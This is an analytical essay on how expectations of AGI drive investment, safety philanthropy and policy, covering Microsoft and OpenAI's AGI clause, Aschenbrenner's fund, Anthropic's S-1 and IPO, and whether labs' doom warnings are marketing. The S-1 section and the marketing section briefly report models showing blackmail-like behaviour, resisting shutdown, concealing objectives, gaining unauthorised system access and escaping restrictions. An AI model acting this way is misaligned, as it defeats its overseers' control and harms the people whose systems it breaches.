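When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, its licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built AGI. OpenAI also capped its investors' profits and advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it might be hard to know what role money would play after AGI. On paper, the sooner Microsoft expected AGI, the less it should have been willing to pay.

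The arrangement between OpenAI and Microsoft made the definition of AGI worth a great deal of money. The definition in OpenAI's charter would be hard to apply legally. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. Because the test depends on profit, a very profitable chatbot could pass it, and a system that equalled any scientist could fail if it cost too much to run.

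Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote these terms in October 2025. If OpenAI announced AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to confirm it, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if the panel did so earlier. Microsoft also held about 27% of the reorganised company, a stake worth around $135 billion.

The negotiation is better evidence than the essays of what investors believe. In 2019 Microsoft accepted a clause that would affect it only if AGI arrived, and six years later it wanted protection from that clause. Microsoft may not have thought AGI was likely, since a large company will bargain hard over even a 5% chance of losing its main source of AI. It may also have worried more about OpenAI's board announcing AGI too early than about AGI itself.

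### "Situational Awareness" and its fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on safety at OpenAI until the company dismissed him in April 2024. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, an essay series of about 165 pages, in which he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He reached that date by extending two trends. Labs were roughly tripling the computing power behind their best models each year, and better algorithms were adding the equivalent of about another tripling. By his account, such growth had taken models from the level of a preschool child with GPT-2 to that of a bright secondary-school student with GPT-4. Another four years of it might produce a model that could do the work of an AI researcher.

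Aschenbrenner wrote most of the essays as a warning. He argued that the labs' security was too weak to keep their secrets from China, that nobody yet knew how to control systems much smarter than people, and that the US government would have to take charge. But he also forecast computing clusters costing a trillion dollars by the end of the decade and named the industries that would have to supply them.

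He then started an investment firm with the same name as the essays. Its first backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and its director of research was Carl Shulman, who had earlier worked at Yudkowsky's institute. By August 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year, the *Wall Street Journal* reported. Within a few months, he had used the same forecast both as a warning and as a case for investment.

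The fund bought shares in companies that make chips and generate power. Those companies gain when labs spend heavily, whatever the labs end up building, so the fund's profits don't show that the forecast was right. Even if every lab were wrong to expect AGI by 2027, such a fund could do very well for as long as the labs believed it.

### What Anthropic told the public market

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the registration document a company gives the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue a company that misleads them in an S-1, so its lawyers check every claim. An S-1 is therefore a better guide than an essay or a leaked deck to what the company will stand behind, though lawyers also include risks they consider remote, because disclosing a risk makes it harder for investors to sue over it.

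*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems designing and training more capable successors with little or no human work. Mowshowitz takes it to be Anthropic's core business plan and paraphrases the company as claiming that it will lose to its rivals without it. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a passage of the filing in which Anthropic says its models already "write a large and growing share of our code and increasingly perform our research", which includes safety research. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), the company also acknowledges that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models. Together, these statements come close to Mowshowitz's reading, because if every lab's models do its research, a lab that keeps humans in charge of each step will fall behind.

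Anthropic also tells investors about the risks of this plan. In a passage reproduced in Carpenter's scathing blog post, *Anthropic's IPO statement* (2026), the company writes that a flaw in one Claude model could pass into the next and compound across versions in ways that are hard to detect. It also warns that it might not notice a sharp acceleration in its own progress "until after it has occurred".

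A week later, Anthropic strengthened its language, writing in an amended filing of 2 November that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The definition comes from its published Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what its models can do, so meeting the definition has consequences for the company's safety work.

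Dramatic acceleration is a lower bar than full recursive self-improvement, because people may still be directing the work. Anthropic has been much vaguer about the timing of full recursive self-improvement in some places than in others. The timeline that accompanies its *When AI builds itself* gives the date "20XX?" for "closing the loop", the stage at which agents build and train their own successors. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, was more specific in May, the month Anthropic raised $65 billion. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he put the chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. An investor who followed these statements could easily think the company had said "imminently" about full recursive self-improvement.

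The idea of a lead that nobody can catch appeared again in November, in Anthropic's video for its roadshow, the presentations to possible buyers of its shares. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, transcribed the video. In it, Tom Brown, another founder, explained that the company looks for "compute multipliers", ways of training the same model with less computing power. A fourfold multiplier cuts the computing power needed to a quarter. Brown said that the multipliers build on one another (two fourfold gains would make 16), that rivals would find them hard to replicate, and that Claude would eventually discover them by itself, faster and faster.

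This argument is more careful than the one in the 2023 deck because it includes a mechanism and sets no date for the end of the race. But it still doesn't account for competition. OpenAI and Google also have models that do research, and a rival can find the same technique independently or hire someone who knows it. If all the leading labs speed up together, none of them gains a lead that would justify a $10 trillion prize.

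### How the filing words extinction and safety

Anthropic states in the S-1 that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people "within our organization" share this concern. By Nolan's count, about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages cover risks. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports Reuters' comparison of an earlier draft with the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI. Anthropic's draft had about 80 pages of risk factors and 48 pages on its business, while SpaceX's prospectus, which was of similar length, had 38 pages of risk factors.

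Some of the warnings are unusually concrete. Anthropic writes that models have shown behaviour resembling blackmail and have tried to resist shutdown. It says they have also become better at concealing their objectives, which may make their alignment harder for it to measure. Mills adds that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, though the company found no evidence that they were pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic also warns that after a large enough catastrophe, even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be unable to pay.

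Journalists found what Anthropic told investors extraordinarily candid, but Mowshowitz thought it played down the danger. He objects that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats controlling AI as an ordinary engineering problem. Both readings can be right. Anthropic was candid by the standards of ordinary companies, which don't tell investors that their industry might end humanity. But "could pose" is mild wording for a risk that Amodei, according to Nolan, has publicly put at between 10% and 25%.

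It is also unclear whether the warning should lower the price of the shares. If AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shareholders lose everything, but so do people who bought government bonds, so an investor comparing the two has no financial reason to value Anthropic less because of that outcome. Smaller disasters do give investors a reason to value it less, since a cyberattack or a lawsuit could ruin the company without affecting holders of government bonds.

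Anthropic presents safety to customers as a form of quality. It writes that building reliable, trustworthy and secure AI is a collective responsibility and that "the market will reward it". The Straits Times notes that, in the same draft, the company admits that the return on its safety spending is unclear and calls the work "resource-intensive". It does not disclose what it spends, though it said earlier that safety took about 6% of its research computing in a sample week in July. It also says that new models drive customers' usage, and therefore its revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. Buyers of the shares would reasonably conclude that Anthropic will do only as much safety work as its release schedule allows.

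A market that rewards reliability won't necessarily reward a supplier for refusing its own government, and Anthropic has clearly lost business by keeping one of its commitments. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the government use them for all lawful purposes, including mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic warns in the S-1 that the dispute could drive away other customers.

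### The share sale

Buyers of Anthropic's new shares get very little control. The cover of its *Form S-1* (2026) describes a structure meant to protect the company's public purpose, the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees should have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. On most other matters, a single share held by a company of the seven founders carries 50.1% of the vote. Class A shares, which the public can buy, have one vote each, and Class N shares, for business partners, have none. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks it is better suited to corporate governance than to AI safety.

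Investors still bought shares in Anthropic's public offering. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it and some existing shareholders had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion. The previous record for a public offering was the roughly $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of Class N shares to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC.

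Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, opening at $111.50 and closing at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. The close valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives $1.3 trillion for the same close. The reports apparently use different share counts, since the larger figure implies about 18 billion shares and the smaller about 13 billion. On the larger count, the offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

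The $26 billion from business partners is weaker evidence than the rest that expectations of AGI attract investment. Most of these companies sell Anthropic its chips and computing, or make the parts. According to Rijo, Google alone expects about $121 billion from Anthropic under existing commitments. A supplier can gain from keeping such a customer well funded even if the customer never builds AGI.

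### Are investors simply paying for revenue?

By 2026 Anthropic could offer investors substantial revenue. Its sales rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, Huxiu reports. Third-quarter sales reached almost $17 billion, about twelve times those of a year earlier. Net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers spent about nine times as much as they had a year before. Computing costs were more than ten times revenue in 2023 but 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026.

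Anthropic's reported loss of $104 billion over nine months overstates how much its business is losing, because most of it came from accounting changes in the value of notes that convert into shares (CNBC, quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Anthropic S-1*). The operating loss for the third quarter was $567 million, which Anthropic attributes mainly to expensive short-term computing and a programme that matches employees' donations.

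By a rough calculation, this business supports a value of about $424 billion, or 28% of the $1.5 trillion price. The calculation assumes that Anthropic eventually keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, a much better margin than it has now, and that investors pay 25 times that profit. The company would then be worth a little over six times its annual revenue, which would be $68 billion if every quarter matched the third.

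Growth accounts for more of the price, but how much more depends on how soon it slows. Revenue grew by 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026 and by 47% between the second and third. If the quarterly growth rate keeps halving every quarter, annual revenue will level off near $105 billion, and the business will be worth about $655 billion, or 44% of the price. For revenue to justify the whole price without AGI, and still give investors 15% a year, it would have to reach about $365 billion within three years, slightly less than Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in during 2025. Anthropic would have to grow by 75% a year, which is very fast for a company of its size but far slower than it has been growing.

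Anthropic's valuation has also followed its sales closely. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May. By the time it set the offer price, its value had risen by about 43%, excluding the new money it raised in November, while quarterly revenue had risen by 47%. If buyers had been paying mainly for the prospect of AGI, the price should have moved more with news about AGI and less with the company's financial results.

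Existing sales and quickly fading growth can explain a little over two-fifths of the offer price, and sustained growth could explain all of it. Under the invented example's assumptions, a 13% chance of a $10 trillion prize in three years would cover the rest of the price if growth fades quickly. If AGI were 15 years away, the chance would have to be about 69%, which hardly anyone would give a single lab. An investor who doubts that Anthropic can keep growing therefore needs to believe in early AGI to consider $83 a fair price. In 2023 every investor needed some such belief, because $41 million of sales could support only a few hundred million dollars of value.

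The two explanations are hard to separate beyond that point. Customers pay for models that do more of their work each year, and many investors take the same improvement as evidence that AGI is coming. Anthropic's spending depends on that improvement continuing. By the time of the amended filing, the company had committed to spend about $895 billion over the next two decades, nearly all of it on computing. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, and customers can cut their usage much faster than Anthropic can cancel a lease. Whether or not its investors expect AGI, the company is counting on demand for AI growing to several times its current level.

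### Where OpenAI's listing stands

OpenAI has not yet faced the same test. It had confidentially filed draft papers by June 2026, according to Parekh (2026) in the industry newsletter *AI*. At the time, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that investors would probably be able to read OpenAI's S-1 before Anthropic priced its shares. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* named Cooley and Wachtell as the law firms working on OpenAI's offering. By 28 October, two days after Anthropic's filing, the market expected OpenAI to list in 2027, according to Parekh.

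## What has the expectation brought safety organisations?

Donors who fear AI have as much reason as investors to care about dates. Someone who expects a disaster in 50 years could invest $10 million in shares, earn 5% a year above inflation and have about $90 million to spend 45 years later, when people will probably understand the danger much better. Someone who expects it in five years has to spend the $10 million now, on whatever work already looks useful. A minister can leave a disaster expected in 50 years to a distant successor, but one expected in five years may happen under the next government.

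Waiting is less attractive than this arithmetic suggests, because $90 million can't fund experienced researchers if nobody has trained them. Donors therefore have some reason to start early even if the risk is distant.

### How funders use timelines

When Open Philanthropy made AI a priority in 2016, Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that a philanthropist should in a sense treat a 20-year window as "urgent", because philanthropy often works by supporting people and institutions long before they produce results. If he had thought the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was negligible, he would still have funded work on it, but as a lower priority.

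The 20-year window also made safety research look more feasible. Karnofsky had once given a lot of weight to the argument that transformative AI would be so unlike existing systems that nobody could usefully study its safety in advance. That argument was much weaker if transformative AI might arrive within two decades.

In September 2022 the Future Fund, FTX's philanthropic fund, offered prizes for analyses that changed its AGI timeline. Nick Beckstead announced that the fund put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 20%, defining AGI as AI that could cheaply replace human labour in any job. An analysis that moved this estimate down to 10% or up to 45% would win $500,000, and one that moved it below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million. Beckstead wrote that better answers could change how the fund allocated "hundreds of millions of dollars". The fund's staff resigned when FTX collapsed, before the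 contest closed.

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, and now has a team that plans for transformative AI arriving within a few years. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving's president, Emily Oehlsen, gives two main reasons for spending more and deciding faster. She and many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they used to. She also expects a lot of money from new donors, and wants safety organisations to hire and plan before that money arrives.

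Most grants now need active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute.

Shorter timelines have also changed which projects get funded. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, Coefficient Giving's staff now spend more time identifying gaps and finding people to start organisations to fill them. To make time for this, they closed an open call for proposals. The post warns that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. A commenter doubted this and named five existing organisations that could each use another $10 million. The reply was that some groups want other funders, some don't meet the bar for further funding, and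 some are waiting for staff to investigate them.

### Money and people

In 2015 two of the main organisations in the field, MIRI and Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, each had a budget of about $1 million, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). Later estimates appear in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest compiled in mid-2026. They cover different things:

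| Year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2 million | Budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute |
| 2017 | $9 million | One estimate of all AI safety spending |
| 2019 | $40 million | Spending by effective altruists, based on Open Philanthropy's grants database |
| 2023 | $80 million | Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund |
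| 2024 | $81 million | The same three funders |
| 2025 | $550 million | Funders in the bulletin |
| 2026 | $1.8 billion | The bulletin's forecasts for those funders |

The apparent jump in 2025 comes partly from a change in what people counted. The *Overview* credits Open Philanthropy with $63.6 million in 2024, while Coefficient Giving reports $168 million for the same year, probably because its total also includes security and efforts to bring people into the field. By Coefficient Giving's own figures, its giving rose to $351 million in 2025 and was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, about six times the 2024 total.

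The totals for 2025 and 2026 may count some money twice, because funders give to one another. The 2026 total also relies on guesses. The compiler doubled the amount that Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, moved in the first half of the year. The compiler also estimated $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

The older estimates are no more certain. The philosopher Toby Ord put spending in 2020 at between $10 million and $50 million, a range that allows for anything from almost no growth since 2017 to a fivefold rise. The 2023 figure excludes safety research inside companies. The *Overview* puts that research at roughly $32 million a year, based on a guess at the size of four companies' safety teams and a doubling of the total salary bill to cover other costs.

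The number of people working on AI safety has grown more slowly than the funding. *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* reports a widely quoted count, which estimated that the field had about 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. The estimates come from listing relevant organisations, visiting their websites and estimating how many full-time staff each had working on safety. The number of technical researchers doubled, from 300 to 600, while the number of people working on policy, governance and advocacy rose from 100 to 500. About 135 of the people counted in 2025 work for government bodies in Britain, the European Union and the United States that did not exist before 2023.

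These numbers are rough. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical safety staff, not the 10 on the list. Someone at a Cambridge centre listed with 25 thought perhaps a quarter of its work concerned risks from transformative AI. The count also misses many academics and Chinese groups.

Mentions of AI in legislative proceedings around the world also rose, from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023, according to Stanford University's AI Index. The index counts every mention, whether the debate is about extinction or exam cheating.

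### The Statement on AI Risk

In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $4 million to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. On 30 May the center published a 22-word statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside other risks "such as pandemics and nuclear war". Politicians quoted it more than any other warning that year.

Two months earlier, another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, had called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. More than 1,000 people signed its letter, but few of them worked at the leading labs. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, wanted wording that people could sign even if they disagreed about the dangers and remedies. He told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, that a long list of policies "dilutes the message".

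The statement went first to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google to speak more freely about AI's dangers. It then reached the labs. More than 350 people signed, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta had signed. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, also signed, as did professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

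The chief executives' signatures changed how journalists presented the story. The organisers' headline credited the warning to "Top AI Scientists", but the *New York Times* put "industry leaders" in its headline, and DW's was *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such fears only in private. The head of a company who called its product dangerous was much harder to dismiss than a philosopher who did, at least for anyone who thought he had nothing to gain by it. In 2026 an opinion piece, Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause*, still pointed out that the executives had signed voluntarily.

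The statement gives no date for AGI, so people who expected it in 2030 and people who expected it in 2100 could both sign. This helped Hendrycks gather signatures but left politicians to decide how urgent the problem was.

### From the statement to Bletchley

In her annual address on 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, recalled the extinction warning and proposed a global panel to study the dangers of AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (ANSA, 2023). She said that AI was moving "faster than even its developers anticipated", which left a "narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it (Newsio, 2023). In the same speech she offered AI start-ups quicker access to Europe's supercomputers, which would help them build more AI.

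Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted the statement in a speech on 26 October, a week before he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. According to the transcript in *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Speech on AI*, he described losing control of AI as a risk "in the most unlikely but extreme cases". The Independent's article, headlined *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023), replaced those words with an ellipsis when it quoted the passage. Sunak had opened the speech by calling himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology, but The Spectator Australia's *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (2023) suggested the nickname "Dr Doom".

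He also announced a British AI Safety Institute. At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union warned in a joint declaration of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not mention extinction. The United States announced its own institute the same week, and by November 2024 an international network of such bodies had ten members. In 2025 both countries dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

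The statement gave leaders a sentence to quote, but it can't have caused all of this. The British government had announced £100 million for the AI taskforce that grew into the institute on 24 April 2023, five weeks before the statement appeared.

### How did existential risk enter policy?

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue in the journal *AI and Ethics* that the narrative of catastrophic AI has already shaped policy decisions. They cite von der Leyen's speech, the European Commission's choice of Bengio to chair one of the groups drafting its code of practice for general-purpose AI, and California's SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety helped draft that bill, which would have required safety testing of the most advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

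These examples come from the introduction. The research itself is a review of academic papers on AI and existential risk. In September 2024 the researchers searched two large databases, Scopus and Web of Science, and found 233 items. Removing duplicates and papers that did not fit their criteria left 81, each read by at least two of the three researchers. They found that the papers often compared AI with people, calculated probabilities for events without precedent, and almost never discussed chips, money, companies or politics. They think the probabilities make authors look like experts who can calculate the future, and that claims of having little time left to act put pressure on readers.

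This is useful evidence about the academic literature, but it does not show how any of that literature reached a minister. Researchers would need drafts, minutes or interviews with officials to show that. Bareis and colleagues note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, and their method excluded all three. They also acknowledge that the two databases miss some scientific views.

One of their American examples is doubtful. They write that the venture capitalists Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, through their ties to Vice President JD Vance, helped move existential risk to the centre of US policy. Andreessen's 2023 manifesto lists existential risk among the ideas he opposes, and Vance told a summit in Paris in 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

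*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, cites a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy that placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The funder therefore had access to an important office before ChatGPT existed, but the placement does not establish what Katz advised or whether Heinrich would have acted differently without him.

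### Short timelines or ChatGPT?

A simpler explanation for the growth is that millions of people tried ChatGPT after November 2022 and saw how quickly AI was improving. This accounts well for the speed of the political response. Britain announced its taskforce less than five months after ChatGPT's release, and ministers could worry about disinformation or cyberattacks without a forecast of AGI.

The expectation of imminent AGI does less to explain how the safety organisations began. Spending on AI safety had already grown from about $9 million to about $40 million between 2017 and 2019, and the Future Fund gave roughly $32 million between February and August 2022. The donors were acting on 10% or 20% chances of transformative AI within two decades. They had seen earlier advances in AI, but the public had not yet tried a capable chatbot. The donors had been paying people to prepare advice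 for years before politicians wanted it.

Donations also did not rise steadily after ChatGPT's release. The three funders in the table gave almost the same total in 2024 as in 2023. Large multi-year grants make annual comparisons unreliable, but the big increase came only in 2025 and 2026.

By then, visible progress and short timelines were hard to separate. Oehlsen writes that her timelines shortened largely because of better models, AI agents that write software, her daily use of AI and the "unprecedented revenue growth" of frontier labs. The largest AI safety funder is therefore spending more partly because of the same sales figures that attract investors to Anthropic.

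The funder also had more money to give. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient Giving's total giving rose by more than 50% in 2025. Its AI safety grants reached $351 million, whereas 50% growth would have brought them to $252 million, so roughly half of the increase came from a shift towards AI and the rest from a larger total budget. Shorter timelines probably explain much of that shift, though biosecurity grants grew just as fast. Wealth from AI may also be paying for other causes. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* argues that this wealth now helps determine budgets for bednets and vaccination.

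### The costs that advocates foresaw

In 2016 Karnofsky worried that raising the profile of AI risk would produce exaggerated news stories, which could lead to premature regulation and turn AI researchers against the subject. He thought some exaggeration had already happened. He also expected that people paid to study the misuse of AI would have an incentive to attract as much attention as possible, and he feared that his own advisers and the effective altruism movement formed an "echo chamber".

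Forecasts with dates also put trust at risk. If Beckstead was right to give AGI a 20% chance by 2043, there was still an 80% chance that it would not arrive by then, and anyone who remembered only the date would think he had been wrong. The Future Fund publicly considered a worse possibility, that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow", and offered its prizes partly to find out whether that was true.

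Karnofsky responded to these dangers by going slowly. He wanted to seek a lot of advice and reflect on it before committing to large grants. His team asked 35 AI researchers outside its circle to talk, and 25 did, though a few prominent people who were likely to be sceptical declined. A 12-day approval leaves little time for that. Coefficient Giving can reply that a delay of several months does much more harm if transformative AI is only a few years away, but if it is wrong about the date, it will have taken the extra risk of bad grants for little benefit.

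Work that takes many years is the easiest to neglect. Oehlsen says most of Coefficient Giving's work is worth doing even if timelines are long, and its other AI teams plan for a range of dates. But its largest recent grants cover fairly short periods. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that people can't trust, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years, and the forecasting group Epoch AI $68 million over three. In 2021, by contrast, Open Philanthropy gave Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI $11 million over five years, about as long as an American doctorate takes.

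## Are the labs' warnings of catastrophe marketing?

Many people suspect that the frontier labs' warnings of catastrophe are marketing. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Michael Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, joked that if AI can wipe out civilisation, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". He wrote this about two weeks before Anthropic filed its S-1.

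The suspicion that the warnings are marketing rests on the following argument. A technology that could kill everyone must be very powerful, and customers and investors pay more for powerful technology. The people who run the labs know this, so they issue the warnings to attract customers and investors.

Evidence about sales and share prices can test the first two steps, but the last step is about motive and does not follow from the others. A dentist who warns patients about gum disease knows that the warning brings in business, but may still be giving it because the patients have gum disease.

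Serazio thinks the labs' warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or not". The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* goes further in discussing *The Adolescence of Technology*, the essay on AI's dangers that Amodei published in January 2026. It argues that calling AI the most consequential technology in history both cautions the public and excites investors, that presenting Anthropic as the responsible lab sets it apart from competitors, and that the threat from China makes the next funding round feel patriotic.

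### How critics can help the seller

A warning can work as advertising even when the person repeating it dislikes the company. In 2021, Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word *criti-hype* for criticism that relies on the hype about a technology and adds to it. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI products that cannot do what their makers promise, cites Senator Jeff Merkley's worry that governments would use emotion-recognition software to pick out dissidents in public places. People do not express emotions uniformly enough for such software to read them reliably. A senator who assumes that it works might get it banned at protests, while employers keep using it to screen job applicants and its makers cite the senator's warning as evidence that it is accurate.

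Vinsel's term "criti-hype" fits only when the critic has taken a false or untested claim on trust. Campaigners against nuclear weapons also told people that the bombs were powerful, and they were right. Anyone who calls extinction warnings criti-hype is assuming that AI could not do what the warnings describe, so the label can't be used to prove it. The New Republic accuses Anthropic of selling fear but also writes that "we are sprinting toward a cliff", which makes its own article criti-hype if the danger isn't real.

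Gloomy forecasts also spread widely without help from a company. Audétat (2022) argues in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* that researchers and companies compete for a fixed supply of public attention, and that by about 2010 the promises of earlier decades had become too optimistic to be credible. Stories of disruption replaced them. He also cites the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane's 1923 prediction of pregnancies outside the body, which became famous through *Brave New World*, the novel in which Haldane's friend Aldous Huxley mocked it.

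Audétat's main case is a 2013 Oxford study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, which estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation. Newspapers turned this into a forecast that machines would take half of all jobs by 2034. A year later the Pew Research Center published more balanced predictions, in which new jobs made up for lost ones, and hardly anyone reported them. Other institutions produced about 200 reports on the future of work between 2013 and 2018, two-thirds of them in the last two years of that period.

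This is good evidence that pessimism attracts attention, but weaker evidence that it attracts money. Audétat says the hype eventually brought investment but does not measure how much of that investment came from the gloomy stories. Frey and Osborne also had no AI product to sell.

The excitement faded in March 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a woman in Arizona and journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook data in political campaigns. Because AI had worked badly in the crash, the grand predictions that it would work well enough to cause mass unemployment became harder to believe.

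### Which dangers imply power?

The computer scientist Cal Newport calls the labs' warnings "doom trolling". In his blog post *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford publishing a glossy report warning that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less careful manufacturers exist. He means the example to show that the labs' behaviour is absurd, but it also counts against the marketing argument, since a risk of fire would not persuade anyone to buy a truck.

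A model's danger suggests that it has useful abilities only when the danger comes from something the model does well. A model that can find security flaws in any company's software is dangerous for the same reason that a security team would pay for it. A model that ignores instructions or conceals its mistakes is more like a truck that catches fire, which is dangerous because it is defective.

Many real incidents make a model look both capable and unsafe to use. In a TechCrunch discussion in September 2026, the editor Kirsten Korosec suggested that the labs' accounts of models escaping their restrictions amount to showing off, perhaps unintentionally, because nobody fears losing control of a weak model. Her colleague Sean O'Kane thought the recent incidents looked too messy for publicity. He had in mind an internal OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A customer could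 reasonably conclude from that attack that OpenAI's models are very capable and that trusting one with the customer's own passwords would be unwise.

A lab can also call a model dangerous when it is not very powerful. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but released only a version less than a tenth that size. The company feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam, but it did not mention extinction. Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built a text generator too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused it of seeking publicity.

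OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November. By then it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Two recent Brown University graduates had already published their own copy, which cost roughly $50,000 in computing to train. Meanwhile, OpenAI had created its for-profit arm in March and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft in July.

These events fit the marketing argument fairly well. OpenAI's caution brought it far more attention than an ordinary release would have, and the danger did not appear when expected. But OpenAI had no commercial product based on GPT-2, and it gave the full model away nine months later, an odd choice if it was trying to raise the model's price by keeping it scarce. It described the staged release as an experiment in giving people time to prepare. Machine-written spam and fake articles became common a few years later, when models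 were better, so OpenAI was wrong about the timing more than about the kind of misuse.

### Do customers pay for danger?

In April 2026 Sam Altman, head of the rival lab OpenAI, made this accusation against Anthropic, which had limited its model Claude Mythos to a few selected organisations and warned that it could carry out cyberattacks. Altman called this "clearly incredible marketing". Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes his version of the pitch, in which a company announces that it has built a bomb and adds that "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". He also suggested that some people in the industry use safety as a reason to keep AI in a few hands.

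Altman's charge is more specific than Serazio's. A company that fears cyberattacks by AI has a reason to buy AI that can find its weak points first, and the lab that warned of the attacks is an obvious supplier. A lab that warns of extinction has no similar product to sell, because nobody can buy a private defence against extinction.

Altman had his own reasons to say this. OpenAI competes with Anthropic for customers, and he was contrasting Anthropic's restrictions with OpenAI's preference for broad releases. He had also led OpenAI for most of the staged release of GPT-2.

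Restricting a model to selected organisations costs a company revenue if it turns away paying customers, but it costs little if those organisations are the biggest buyers or the company lacks the computers to serve anyone else. Checking whether the danger is real is easier than working out what the restriction cost. If a model finds a flaw in widely used software, the people who maintain that software can confirm it. A warning confirmed in this way is not invented, though it may still be excellent marketing.

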